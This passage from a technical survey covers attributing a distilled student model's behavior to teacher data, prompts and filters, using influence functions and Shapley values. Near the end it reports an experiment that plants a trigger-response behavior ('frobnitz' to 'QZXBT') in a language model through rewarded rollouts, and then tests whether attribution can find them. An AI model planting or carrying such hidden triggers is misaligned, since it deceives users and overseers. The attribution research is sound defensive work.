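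Multiplying by $\tau(x)$ and adding over the accepted examples gives the influence of $f$ on the student. Suppose the filter accepts B with probability 0.5, and extra weight on $f$ raises this probability at a rate of 0.1. The share of A's in the training set then falls at a rate of 0.0375. Replacing an A with a B lowers the measurement by 3, so the influence is $-3 \times 0.0375 = -0.1125$ per accepted example.

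The chain now has two branches, one through the teacher and one through the filter. If the same document appears in the training data of both the teacher and the filter, its small effects along the two branches add. If the filter learned from another model's ratings, its branch is also a distillation chain.

An investigator can also score the outputs that the filter rejected. The student-side formula needs only the gradient of an output's loss, so the investigator can use it to estimate how the student would have changed if the filter had kept that output.

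### Prompts as inputs

A prompt set is a distribution $r(u)$ over prompts, and a developer can change how much weight each prompt gets. Let $V(u)$ be the average student-side score of the accepted replies to $u$. Moving one example's worth of the dataset from the usual mix to prompt $u$ changes the measurement by about

$$V(u) - \mathbb{E}_{u'\sim r}\big[V(u')\big]$$

Without a filter, the prompt in the example has $V = 0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$. If this prompt supplies half the dataset and a prompt with $V = 0.2$ supplies the other half, the average is 0.5, so shifting one example toward the first prompt gains 0.3. This calculation does not require the teacher's Hessian or training data, so an investigator can trace a behavior to prompts even when the teacher's data are unavailable.

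The filter also affects each prompt's weight. If the developer fixes only the total number of accepted replies, a prompt's share of the dataset is proportional to $r(u)Z(u)$, its sampling frequency times its acceptance rate. A prompt with a 10% acceptance rate supplies a ninth as many examples as an equally common prompt with a 90% rate.

Rewording a prompt, by contrast, is a discrete change. An investigator can generate replies with each wording and compare the values of $V$. Alternatively, a model can write the instructions, and its probability of writing each wording is differentiable.

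### Tuning instructions by their influence

*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write instructions for a much larger teacher, whose weights stay frozen. The smaller model reads a source document and writes a rubric, a list of qualities that a good question and answer about the document should have. The teacher reads the document and the rubric and writes one question–answer pair. The rubric's reward is the pair's estimated influence on the student's performance on validation questions, or −0.1 if the pair fails basic checks. GRPO then makes well-rewarded rubrics more likely, applying the score-function gradient to the rubric writer instead of the teacher.

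For medicine, training Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting data raised its average over six benchmarks from 45.3% to 53.4%. Fan and colleagues also tuned rubrics with other rewards in place of influence. The average was 48.5% with a language model's ratings of text quality, 47.8% with similarity to educational web text, and 50.1% with a combined score for qualities such as readability and reasoning. The comparison is flawed because the validation questions came from the test set of MedQA, one of the six benchmarks. Without MedQA, the influence reward still leads the closest alternative by 2.7 points.

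Fine-tuning on random subsets of the synthetic data provided another check on the scores. A subset's combined influence score accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy with 2,000 examples and 54% with 4,000. This is decent evidence for the student's side of the chain, but the calculation doesn't include the teacher's training data.

The rewards are better for ranking instructions than for measuring their value. Each rubric produces only one pair, so its reward is a single noisy sample of the scores it could have received. Fan and colleagues list this indirect assignment of credit as a limitation, though training became steadier when they compared 15 rubrics per document instead of 5. The influence score is also based on a cosine, which discards the size of the pair's gradient. Most importantly, every comparison holds the document and the teacher constant. A rubric that requires careful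 reasoning about drug doses may get a high reward only because the teacher already knows some pharmacology. The reward doesn't separate the rubric's contribution to the student's improvement from that of the data that gave the teacher this knowledge.

### Why influence scores are not shares

Influence is a rate of change, and rates of change may not add up to the total. Suppose the student's gain is $10dpf$, where $d$, $p$ and $f$ are the weights on the teacher data, prompts and filter, all currently 1. The gain is 10, but raising any one of the weights increases it at a rate of 10, so the three influences add up to 30. Diminishing returns can make the influences add up to less than the gain. If the gain were $10\sqrt{d}$, the teacher data would be its only source but would have an influence of 5.

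Removing whole inputs instead of changing their weights doesn't solve the problem. With a gain of $10dpf$, removing any one input eliminates the entire gain, so each could be credited with all 10 points.

The same difficulty arises among the suppliers of the teacher's data, since each usually provides many documents. According to *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026), adding up the influence scores of individual examples often underestimates a group's true effect, because the sum leaves out interactions between the examples. The thousand documents that state the same fact, described earlier, are an extreme case.

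### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among contributors by imagining that they join one at a time. Each receives the gain that appears when it joins, averaged over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the gain from a set $S$ of inputs and there are $n$ inputs in all, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

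The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the only rule for dividing credit that has four properties: the shares add up to the total, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and when two measurements are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares for the two.

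Suppose a student gains 4 points when the developer uses the teacher data with default prompts and no filter. The gain is 7 with tuned prompts, 6 with a filter, and 10 with both. Without the teacher data there is no useful teacher, so the gain is always 0.

| Order of joining | Teacher data | Prompts | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, prompts, filter | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Data, filter, prompts | 4 | 4 | 2 |
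| Prompts, data, filter | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Filter, data, prompts | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompts, filter, data | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, prompts, data | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 |

A developer who follows only the pipeline's order would use the first row. Another option is to put the data first and treat the prompts and filter as equals, which means averaging the first two rows.

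| Rule | Teacher data | Prompts | Filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at a time | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Shapley value | 6.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 10 |
| Fixed order: data, prompts, filter | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Data first, then prompts and filter as equals | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

All four rules use the same facts about the pipeline. Their shares for the teacher data still range from 4 to 10.

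The gains for these combinations have to be measured by running the pipeline with inputs missing, usually several times to average out the randomness. Chained estimates can't replace these runs because they don't capture interactions between inputs. If an investigator estimated each combination's gain by adding up influence scores, an input would get the same share in every order, and its Shapley value would equal its influence score. Running every combination is manageable for three inputs, which have 8, but twenty suppliers of teacher data have about a million, each of which requires training a teacher and a student.

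For image generators, Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the full model and restricting its prompts to those associated with the chosen contributors. This assumes that the model would produce much the same images for those prompts if it had been trained without the other contributors' data. In a distillation pipeline, the equivalent shortcut would measure the effect of changing the prompts rather than of removing teacher data, so it would confuse credit for the prompts with credit for the data.

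### Following the order of production

The Shapley value gives equal credit to contributors with equal effects, so copied data can earn as much credit as the original. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that packages other people's data for sale. By duplicating the whole dataset, the company can claim half of the value without adding any information.

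Replacing a dataset with its exact copy never changes the resulting model, so the two are interchangeable and get equal shares of the credit. If duplicating everything leaves the model unchanged, the total credit stays the same and half of it moves from the originals to the copies.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, develop the remedy, Asymmetric Data Shapley, into a method for pipelines that combine data, derived data and services. The investigator sorts contributions into ordered groups $G_1, \dots, G_Q$ according to the pipeline's records. A contribution belongs in a later group if it depends on an earlier one, and contributions with no such dependence on each other share a group. The method then averages only over orders that respect the groups. If $U_{q-1}$ is everything in the groups before $G_q$, a contribution $i$ in $G_q$ receives

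$$\phi_i^\sigma = \frac{1}{|G_q|!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(U_{q-1}\cup \mathrm{Pre}_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(U_{q-1}\cup \mathrm{Pre}_\pi(i))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of ordered groups, $\pi$ runs over the orders within $G_q$ and $\mathrm{Pre}_\pi(i)$ is the set of group members that come before $i$. With a single group, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

The four axioms carry over with two changes. First, a contribution gets nothing if it makes no difference at its actual place in the pipeline, even if it would elsewhere. Second, equal treatment applies only within a group. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies the revised axioms for a given set of groups. Each group receives exactly the gain it adds when it joins, so copies that add nothing receive nothing.

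The ordinary Shapley value can depend on combinations that never occur in practice. Suppose a dataset adds $a$ points and a service that audits its labels adds another $\gamma$. The ordinary Shapley value also requires a value $x$ for the audit with no data to audit. It credits the data with $a + (\gamma - x)/2$ and the audit with $(\gamma + x)/2$, so with the natural choice of $x = 0$, half of the audit's gain goes to the data. Asymmetric Data Shapley credits the data with $a$ and the audit with $\gamma$, and never uses $x$.

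In the other example, two suppliers provide identical data at successive training stages. The first dataset raises performance by 5 points, and the second raises it by 1, starting from a better model. If the second dataset would also have added 5 points to the original model, the ordinary Shapley value gives each supplier 3 points. Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the first supplier 5 points and the second 1.

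The restriction also reduces the number of combinations to evaluate. Two ordered groups of ten have 2,047 relevant combinations, compared with about a million for twenty contributors in one group. For larger groups, the method samples random orders. If every contribution's gain varies by at most 10 points, about 335 sampled orders are enough to estimate the values of 20 contributors to within 1 point with 95% confidence. That could still require 6,700 runs of the pipeline, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for randomness in training.

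### What the experiments test

Zheng and colleagues first applied the ordinary Shapley value and Asymmetric Data Shapley to 100 synthetic classification problems. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the original data's share of the credit fell to a half when they added one set of exact copies and to a third when they added a second. Asymmetric Data Shapley left the share unchanged. When they instead added useful data for an underrepresented class, the ordinary method gave the new data almost no credit and attributed most of the gain to the original data.

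A second test used handwritten digits. Two suppliers provided overlapping images, some with conflicting labels. A service removed the duplicates, and another contributor supplied an exact copy of the cleaned dataset. The table shows the share of the balanced accuracy above chance credited to each of the four.

| Contribution | Ordinary Shapley | Asymmetric Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Two original datasets | 0.235 | 0.366 |
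| Removal of duplicates | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Copy of the cleaned data | 0.144 | 0 |

The ordinary method's figure for the copy ranged from −0.085 to 0.144, depending on the assumptions about combinations that never occur in the pipeline. These results illustrate the two definitions but can't show which split is fairer, because the axioms already guarantee that useless copies receive no credit.

The experiments on choosing data are more informative. For a census dataset and two sets of handwritten characters, the researchers treated the original examples as already owned and ranked individual examples derived from them. Adding the top-ranked derived examples, or removing the bottom-ranked ones, generally gave better test accuracy with Asymmetric Data Shapley than with the ordinary Shapley value. This makes sense because a buyer who already owns the originals wants to know what the new examples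 add.

In the fine-tuning experiment, a buyer chose one of three 50-example datasets of product ratings in each of 30 rounds and trained a language model on it. In the three datasets, 30%, 60% and 90% of the ratings came from the wrong preference model. Over 15 runs with each of four language models, choosing by Asymmetric Data Shapley gave a lower final error on average than choosing by leave-one-out scores or at random. But the three datasets formed a single group in every round, so the method was the ordinary Shapley value applied to the current model, which leave-one-out also used. The experiment therefore supports averaging over combinations of datasets but gives little evidence about whether production order should affect the split.

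None of these experiments involves a student trained on a teacher's outputs. Applying the method to distillation therefore extends it beyond these experiments, with teacher data in the first group and prompts and filters after it.

### Should production order decide the split?

The case for using production order rests on three claims:

- A contribution's value should depend only on combinations that the actual pipeline could produce.
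- The pipeline's records determine the order, and therefore those combinations.
- Whoever adds a step should receive the whole gain that appears at that step.

Ignoring combinations outside the pipeline avoids arguments about runs that never happened, but it discards information that matters in a negotiation. Suppose the developer could have used a free public teacher, so that the prompts and filter would have produced a 5-point gain without the teacher data. The data's ordinary Shapley share would fall from 6.83 to 5.17, but it would stay at 4 under either rule that puts the data first. Zheng and colleagues consider this stability an advantage because the allocation can't depend on an analyst's guess. A buyer deciding what to pay for the data would still want to know about the free alternative.

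Records may also fail to settle the order. Prompts come before the filter when the pipeline runs, but the developer may have built the filter first and then tuned the prompts to get more outputs past it. In the example, prompts and filter receive 3 points each if prompts come first, and 4 and 2 if the filter does. Zheng and colleagues offer two responses to this uncertainty. If the evidence supports a probability for each order, they average the allocations. If it supports only a range of probabilities, they report a range of shares. For two neighboring groups $G$ and $G'$ that follow a set $U$, the width of that range is the spread in the probabilities multiplied by $|I|$, where

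$$I = v(U\cup G) + v(U\cup G') - v(U) - v(U\cup G\cup G')$$

For the prompts and the filter, $I = 7 + 6 - 4 - 10 = -1$. If the records only narrow the probability that the prompts came first to between 0.6 and 0.8, the prompts' share lies between 3.2 and 3.4 points. In a test with three data-cleaning services, records from 400 past runs reduced the average width of the balanced-accuracy ranges from 0.0197 to 0.0061. Better records can resolve uncertainty about the correct order, but people may still disagree about whether order should determine payment.

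That disagreement is mostly about the third claim. $I$ is positive for substitutes, such as an original and its copy, and the group that comes first then gets more credit. It is negative for complements, which are worth more together than separately, and the group that comes later then gets more. For the teacher data on one side and the prompts and filter on the other, $I = 4 + 0 - 0 - 10 = -6$. If the data comes first, its owners get 4 points, the same as if nobody had tuned a prompt or built a filter, even though the other 6 points could not exist without the data.

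Lee and colleagues state this consequence as an axiom for rules that respect precedence. If a gain appears only when a whole set of contributions is present, any contribution that others in the set depend on gets no credit for that gain. Such a rule protects original contributors from losing credit to copies, but it can give too little credit to data that make later steps possible.

Supporters of the ordered rule can reply with reasonable arguments about incentives, though these don't show that the data contributed only 4 points. The rule guarantees the data's owners their 4 points whatever later contributors do, and the owners can still negotiate for part of the later gains. The prompt writer also has the strongest incentive to improve the prompts when the writer gets all the credit for the improvement.

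Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, penalize orders that violate a priority instead of excluding them, so a developer could favor production order without making it decisive. Different settings gave substantially different valuations of the same data. The earlier paper by Lee and colleagues recommends varying one contributor's priority to see how much the result depends on it. In the example, changing the priority between prompts and filter moves at most one point between them, while changing the position of the teacher data moves up to six, so the developer should openly justify where the teacher data is placed.

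For distillation, the ordered rule is most convincing when someone sells synthetic text that largely repeats data the developer already has. But teacher data and prompts are almost always complements, so the Shapley value or a negotiated share of the later gains reflects the data's role better than a strict order does.

### Causes, payments and legal claims

An input's causal effect depends on what would have happened without it. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole training stage as the difference between the model's actual performance and its performance if the stage's updates had not occurred. In the example, the causal effects of removing each input are 10, 4 and 3 points. The sum of 17 is not a mistake, because several inputs can each be necessary for the same points.

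A payment rule has a different purpose, which is to divide a fixed amount, and it affects what people contribute next time. It can also reward manipulation. Under production order, the prompt writer in the example gains a point if the records list the prompts after the filter. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop contributors from falsifying timestamps or redrawing the boundaries between contributions. The records an audit needs would therefore have to come from someone with no stake in the payment.

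Legal claims may not depend on either calculation. A redundant copy of a document has no value under production order, but making it may still have required permission. An owner who alleges copying needs the same-draw counterfactual described earlier. Fault for a harmful behavior depends on what each party knew and had agreed to check. A filter might have a small Shapley share of the harm even though its operator had promised to catch that kind of output.

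## Where the linear approximation fails

A chained estimate measures how fast a student's behavior changes with small changes in the weight of a teacher training example. To predict the effect of removing the example, the investigator assumes that this rate stays constant as the weight falls to zero. Depending on the pipeline, the student's actual behavior departs from this linear prediction gradually or abruptly.

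### Curvature at each stage

Suppose an investigator removes a group of teacher examples gradually, with $t$ running from 0 (all present) to 1 (all gone). Let $\theta(t)$ be the teacher's weights along the way, and let $M(\theta)$ be the average measurement of students that train on the output of a teacher with weights $\theta$. Expanding the composed function $M(\theta(t))$ to second order gives

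$$M(\theta(1)) - M(\theta(0)) \approx \underbrace{\nabla M^\top \theta'}_{\text{chained estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\nabla M^\top \theta''}_{\text{teacher's curvature}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\theta'^\top\, \nabla^2 M\; \theta'}_{\text{student's curvature}}$$

with every derivative taken at $t = 0$. The calculus is standard, but applying it to distillation extends published work.

The teacher's curvature is multiplied by the student's slope $\nabla M$, so it adds to the error only in directions where changing the teacher changes the student. The student's curvature is multiplied by the square of the teacher's shift, so doubling the shift quadruples this part of the error.

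In the earlier example with a line as the teacher and a parabola as the student, the student's weight was an exact multiple of the teacher's slope, so only the teacher's curvature contributed to the second-order correction. The chained estimate for removing (1,3) was −1.324. Adding the teacher's curvature brings it to −1.544, close to the exact −1.588.

The linear estimate for each stage can look accurate even when the chained estimate is badly wrong. Suppose removing a group of training examples shifts one teacher weight by −1.05, where the linear estimate is −1, and the student's measurement changes by $\delta + \delta^2$ when that weight changes by $\delta$. An investigator who tests the student's stage by changing the weight by −0.05 sees the measurement change by −0.0475, where the linear estimate is −0.05. Each stage's estimate is off by about 5%. But the chained estimate is −1, and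 the actual change is −1.05 + 1.1025, or about +0.05. The test didn't reveal this error because the teacher's shift is 21 times as large as the change tested, which makes the $\delta^2$ term too large to ignore.

To avoid the student's part of the error without retraining the teacher, an investigator can add the estimated shift to the teacher's weights, generate new text with the shifted teacher, filter it, and train a student on the result. In the example, this predicts a change of −1 + 1 = 0, which is much closer to the actual change than −1. The teacher's part of the error remains, but every later step is run rather than estimated. No experiment has tested this extension of published methods.

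### Why the two accuracy figures don't multiply

Researchers often report an influence method's accuracy as a correlation between predicted and actual effects. Multiplying the correlations for the two stages does not give the accuracy of the chain, so 0.9 for the teacher's stage and 0.8 for the student's do not imply 0.72 overall. The teacher's correlation is calculated across teacher examples and the student's across synthetic examples, and neither measures the errors in the sum that joins the two stages.

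Chained scores can be much less accurate than the product of the two stages' correlations with the truth would suggest. Suppose the student-side scores are exactly +1 for one text and −1 for another, so a teacher example's chained score is its effect on the first text minus its effect on the second. Suppose also that most teacher examples affect the two texts almost equally, so that the shared part of the effect has variance 1 and the opposing part has variance 0.001. If each estimate has an independent error with variance 0.02, each teacher-side score has a correlation of 0.99 with the true effect, but the difference between the two scores has a correlation of only 0.30 with the true difference.

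The chain can also be much more accurate than its estimates for individual texts. If 100 texts have the same student-side score, a teacher example has the same true effect on each, and the errors are independent, a correlation of 0.3 between estimated and true effects for each text rises to 0.95 for the sum. Only an end-to-end test can measure the chain's accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran one for pretraining followed by fine-tuning and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.62.

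### Removing large groups

When an investigator removes a lot of data at once, the estimate usually has the right sign but is too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues measured this for logistic regression on five datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, because removing these together should change the model most. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, even though many predictions were far too small.

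The scores also worked on groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the scores ranked crowdworkers by the effect of their examples on the test loss, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 examples, and retraining without them worsened the model's overall test performance, as the scores had predicted.

Theory guarantees neither the good ranking nor the underestimation. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which the influence estimate had the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation. Logistic regression is also an easy case, since its loss has a single minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that the error from the linear approximation in a small neural network rose sharply as more data was removed.

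Later methods add a second-order term but differ in which curvature they include. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) expands the weights' response to the removal, which corresponds to the teacher's curvature above. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead expands the measurement's response to the weights. Its extra term sums over pairs of examples and is large when two examples push the model in similar directions. The method predicted retraining results substantially better than plain influence on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which used a ResNet-9 image classifier. Heo and colleagues argue that the earlier expansion is unstable in neural networks, where the best weights may not change smoothly as data are removed.

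Both methods cover a single training stage. In a chain, the measurement depends on the teacher's weights through the student's entire training, so its second derivatives with respect to those weights are hard to compute. Training the student with the shifted teacher captures the same effect.

### Many copies of one fact

Redundancy is the worst case of group removal, because each copy has almost no effect while the others remain. For $k$ identical training examples in a linear classifier, Koh and colleagues derive a version of the earlier leverage correction:

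$$\text{effect of removing all } k \approx \frac{\text{linear estimate}}{1 - k h}$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy. The correction is small until the removed copies supply most of the resistance to changes in the weights.

In the earlier example, a teacher outputs a fact with probability $n/(n+10)$ after training on $n$ documents that contain it. A linear regression with a penalty of 10 on the squared weight gives the same prediction. Each of the 1,000 documents has leverage 1/1010, and the correction is exact because the loss is quadratic.

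| Documents removed | Linear estimate of the fall in probability | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0049 | 0.0097 |
| 900 | 0.0088 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.0098 | 0.990 |

Distillation can compound the error. Suppose the teacher writes 1,000 synthetic texts that state the fact, the number of such texts falls in proportion to the teacher's probability, and the student learns from them by the same rule as the teacher. Removing all the teacher's documents lowers the student's probability from 0.99 to 0, but the chained estimate of this drop is 0.0001. The estimate for each stage is too small by a factor of about 100, so the chained estimate is too small by a factor of about 10,000.

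The symptom of redundancy is a behavior that the student shows reliably even though no teacher example or synthetic example has a high score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, lists redundancy among the limits of its influence scores. It validated the scores for a single training stage by training 270 models of 67 million parameters each with different groups of data removed, and it cautions that the scores may not predict the size of an effect.

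The remedy is to cluster near-duplicates in both datasets and treat each cluster as a single example. The investigator then has to recompute the Hessian without the cluster or, more reliably, retrain without it.

### Unfinished and unstable training

The influence formula assumes that training ended at a minimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that the estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining in networks where this assumption doesn't hold. For a tiny network trained to classify iris flowers, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 weights and 0.22 for a ResNet-50.

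On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimated effect of removing a training image and the effect measured by retraining. Some of this mismatch came from the retraining itself. Training the original model for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

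Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network width or depth. They blame the usual test, which starts from the trained weights, removes an example and continues training. In a larger network, the test loss jumped during this extra training, a sign that the model had left its original minimum. Their influence estimates were still poor for larger networks on digits and photographs, so the paper weakens the claim about width and depth without showing that the method is reliable.

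Bae and colleagues gave the most useful explanation. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- retraining starts from the original initial weights, whereas the estimate describes a change from the trained weights
- damping holds the weights near their current values
- the original training had not converged
- the estimate is linear
- the inverse-Hessian calculation is approximate

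The first three parts dominated in every task, from regression to a small language model. The paper argues that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), so these parts aren't errors. The PBRF describes how a trained model's weights would change to raise the loss on one example while keeping both the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were.

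| Model, on handwritten digits | Correlation with retraining from the start | With further training from the trained weights | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match with the PBRF is weaker for rankings. In another network, LeNet, the correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation only 0.52.

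Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation for large language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. In a chain, the teacher-side score then describes the existing teacher after a small edit. That may be enough for an engineer debugging one student, but an auditor needs evidence from retraining.

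In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a group's total influence can be near zero because its members all have weak effects or because strong effects cancel. They removed 100 random groups at each of several sizes, for models up to a ResNet-9, and compared the estimated effects with the PBRF. The estimates tended to be less accurate when the scores within a group varied more. Clustering the group and adjusting each cluster's contribution improved the predictions. Because the comparison was with the PBRF, the results support the method for small edits but not for full retraining. The spread of scores within a group is still an easily computed sign that its estimate may be inaccurate.

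Influence estimates also vary randomly between training runs, and a better formula can't remove that variation. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) repeatedly retrained small image classifiers with and without single images, then tested whether each training image's effect on each test image differed from zero. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the initial weights varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied, so most single-image effects were indistinguishable from noise. They recommend relying on attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect. Chaining estimates from student to teacher adds randomness from the teacher's generation of the student's data and from a second training run.

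Longer training and weight decay bring the teacher and student closer to meeting the influence formula's assumptions. If the training records are still available, unrolling can be used without assuming that either model has reached a minimum.

### Influence that changes during training

Analyzing only the final model can give a misleading picture of its training, even if that model is well-behaved. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that one example's influence on another can peak partway through a run or change sign. They avoid the Hessian by sampling many models near a checkpoint and measuring whether the losses on the two examples rise and fall together.

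Lee and colleagues trained a toy network to learn the features of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, and at that stage training on the dog example helps it with the sparrow. Later it learns to tell mammals from birds, and training on the dog example then makes it worse on the sparrow. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern over time. When they removed an example for only part of the run, the effect was largest if they removed it while its estimated influence was at its peak.

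Similar changes appeared in the Pythia language models. Early in training, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets helped the model predict each other, but this relationship later reversed. The mutual influence of tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to grow by step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. In another experiment, giving such patterns extra weight just as the model began to learn them sped up the learning more than doing so earlier.

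A teacher example's influence can change sign during training, so a chained estimate that uses only the teacher's final checkpoint can have the wrong sign for the run as a whole. If the developer generated the synthetic text from an earlier checkpoint, the teacher-side scores must come from that checkpoint. The investigator can also compute the scores at several checkpoints. An example whose score keeps its sign is a safer candidate than one whose score reverses. Adding an example's effects over the run better estimates its total effect, but opposite effects can cancel, so a total near zero doesn't mean that the example never mattered.

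### Greedy decoding

The remaining failures are jumps, and no published experiment has measured their effect on a chained estimate. The examples below are therefore calculations rather than experimental evidence.

With greedy decoding, the teacher always outputs its most probable token. Suppose token A's logit is 0.02 above token B's, and removing one example from the teacher's training data puts it 0.01 below. The teacher then outputs B instead of A, and every later token depends on that change. If the teacher instead sampled between A and B at temperature 1, A's probability would fall only from 0.505 to 0.4975.

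Under greedy decoding, a small shift in the teacher's weights does not change its text until two tokens tie for the highest probability. The derivative of the text is therefore zero before the tie and undefined at it. An investigator can still compute the teacher-side score from log-probabilities, but that score applies to a developer who sampled from the teacher instead of decoding greedily. The problem is worse for long outputs. If a shift in the weights flips each token with a probability of only 0.1%, about 39% of 500-token answers will change in at least one place.

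As a precaution, the investigator can record the gap between the top two logits at every position and compare it with the change that the linear estimate predicts. Where the gap is smaller than the predicted change, the shifted teacher can produce a different answer. Averages over many prompts are easier to handle because, if the gaps vary widely, the share of answers that change grows roughly in proportion to a small shift. The investigator can then estimate the slope by regenerating the whole dataset with small shifts in both directions.

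### Hard thresholds

The linear approximation can fail when removing a document changes the scores that a filter compares to a fixed cutoff. Suppose a quality classifier keeps every output that scores at least 0.5, and retraining it without one document lowers every score by 0.01. If 30 outputs originally scored between 0.50 and 0.51, the student's data loses all 30, and if none did, the data stays the same, but the derivative is zero in both cases. When only the teacher changes, the filter still makes the same decision about any given text, so the earlier formula for accepted outputs applies.

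A cutoff that depends on the other outputs causes a different error. If the developer keeps the best half of a batch, a new high-scoring output displaces the weakest one that would otherwise have passed. If the new output has a student-side score of 0.5 and the displaced one has 0.4, the swap changes the measurement by 0.1, but the ordinary calculation credits the new output with 0.5.

Rerunning a filter takes little compute compared with retraining a model, so the investigator can apply the estimated shift to the filter's weights and count the decisions that change. The investigator can also replace the cutoff with a smooth curve to get a usable derivative, but the answer then depends on how steep the curve is, so the investigator should try several slopes.

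### Text the original teacher never wrote

Removing training data can make a teacher produce outputs it almost never produced before. Suppose safety training lowers the chance that a teacher's output contains a certain kind of harmful instruction from one in ten to one in a million. In a dataset of 10,000 outputs, the original teacher will almost certainly have written no such instructions, while a teacher retrained without the safety data would write about 1,000.

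The linear estimate misses this even if it predicts the change in log-probability perfectly. The log-probability rises by 11.5, which the score-function gradient converts into a change in probability of $11.5 \times 10^{-6}$, or about a tenth of one extra output in the whole dataset.

Reweighting the existing text doesn't help either. Each harmful output would need a weight of 100,000, and the dataset has only a 1% chance of containing one. The reweighted count has the correct average, 1,000, but is almost always zero.

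The weights can reveal when the dataset lacks text that the shifted teacher would produce. Each weight is an existing output's probability under the shifted teacher divided by its probability under the original, and the weights should average 1. If they average 0.9, about a tenth of the shifted teacher's probability is probably on text missing from the dataset, which only new generation can supply. Removing safety data, or other fine-tuning data that suppresses a behavior, calls for retraining because the shifted teacher may itself underestimate such a large change.

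### Repeated generations

When each student becomes the next teacher, a chained estimate multiplies one response per generation, so a consistent error compounds. If each response is estimated 10% too low, the product is 41% too low after five generations and 65% too low after ten.

Because of random sampling, a correct estimate of the average effect can still describe hardly any actual line of models. Suppose each generation writes 10,000 texts, a certain passage appears once in the first dataset, and each student reproduces the passage on average as often as it appeared in that student's training data. The average number of copies stays at one. But a dataset with one copy leads to a dataset with none about 37% of the time, and a lost passage never returns. After ten generations, the passage has vanished from 84% of the lines of descent, and the rest contain about six copies on average. An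 investigator should report how results vary across seeds, and for a particular model should trace the actual datasets one generation at a time.

In online reinforcement learning, each generation lasts a single step. The model writes responses, called rollouts, and trains on them before writing more. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution could find the rollouts behind a planted behavior. The experiment has only one model, so it does not test a teacher–student chain.

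The behavior was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. The attribution task was to identify the rollouts that had received the bonus.

The bonus did cause the behavior. In a closely matched earlier version, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 across three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

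| Share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behavior | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Gradient similarity, early steps only | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Chance, early steps only | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

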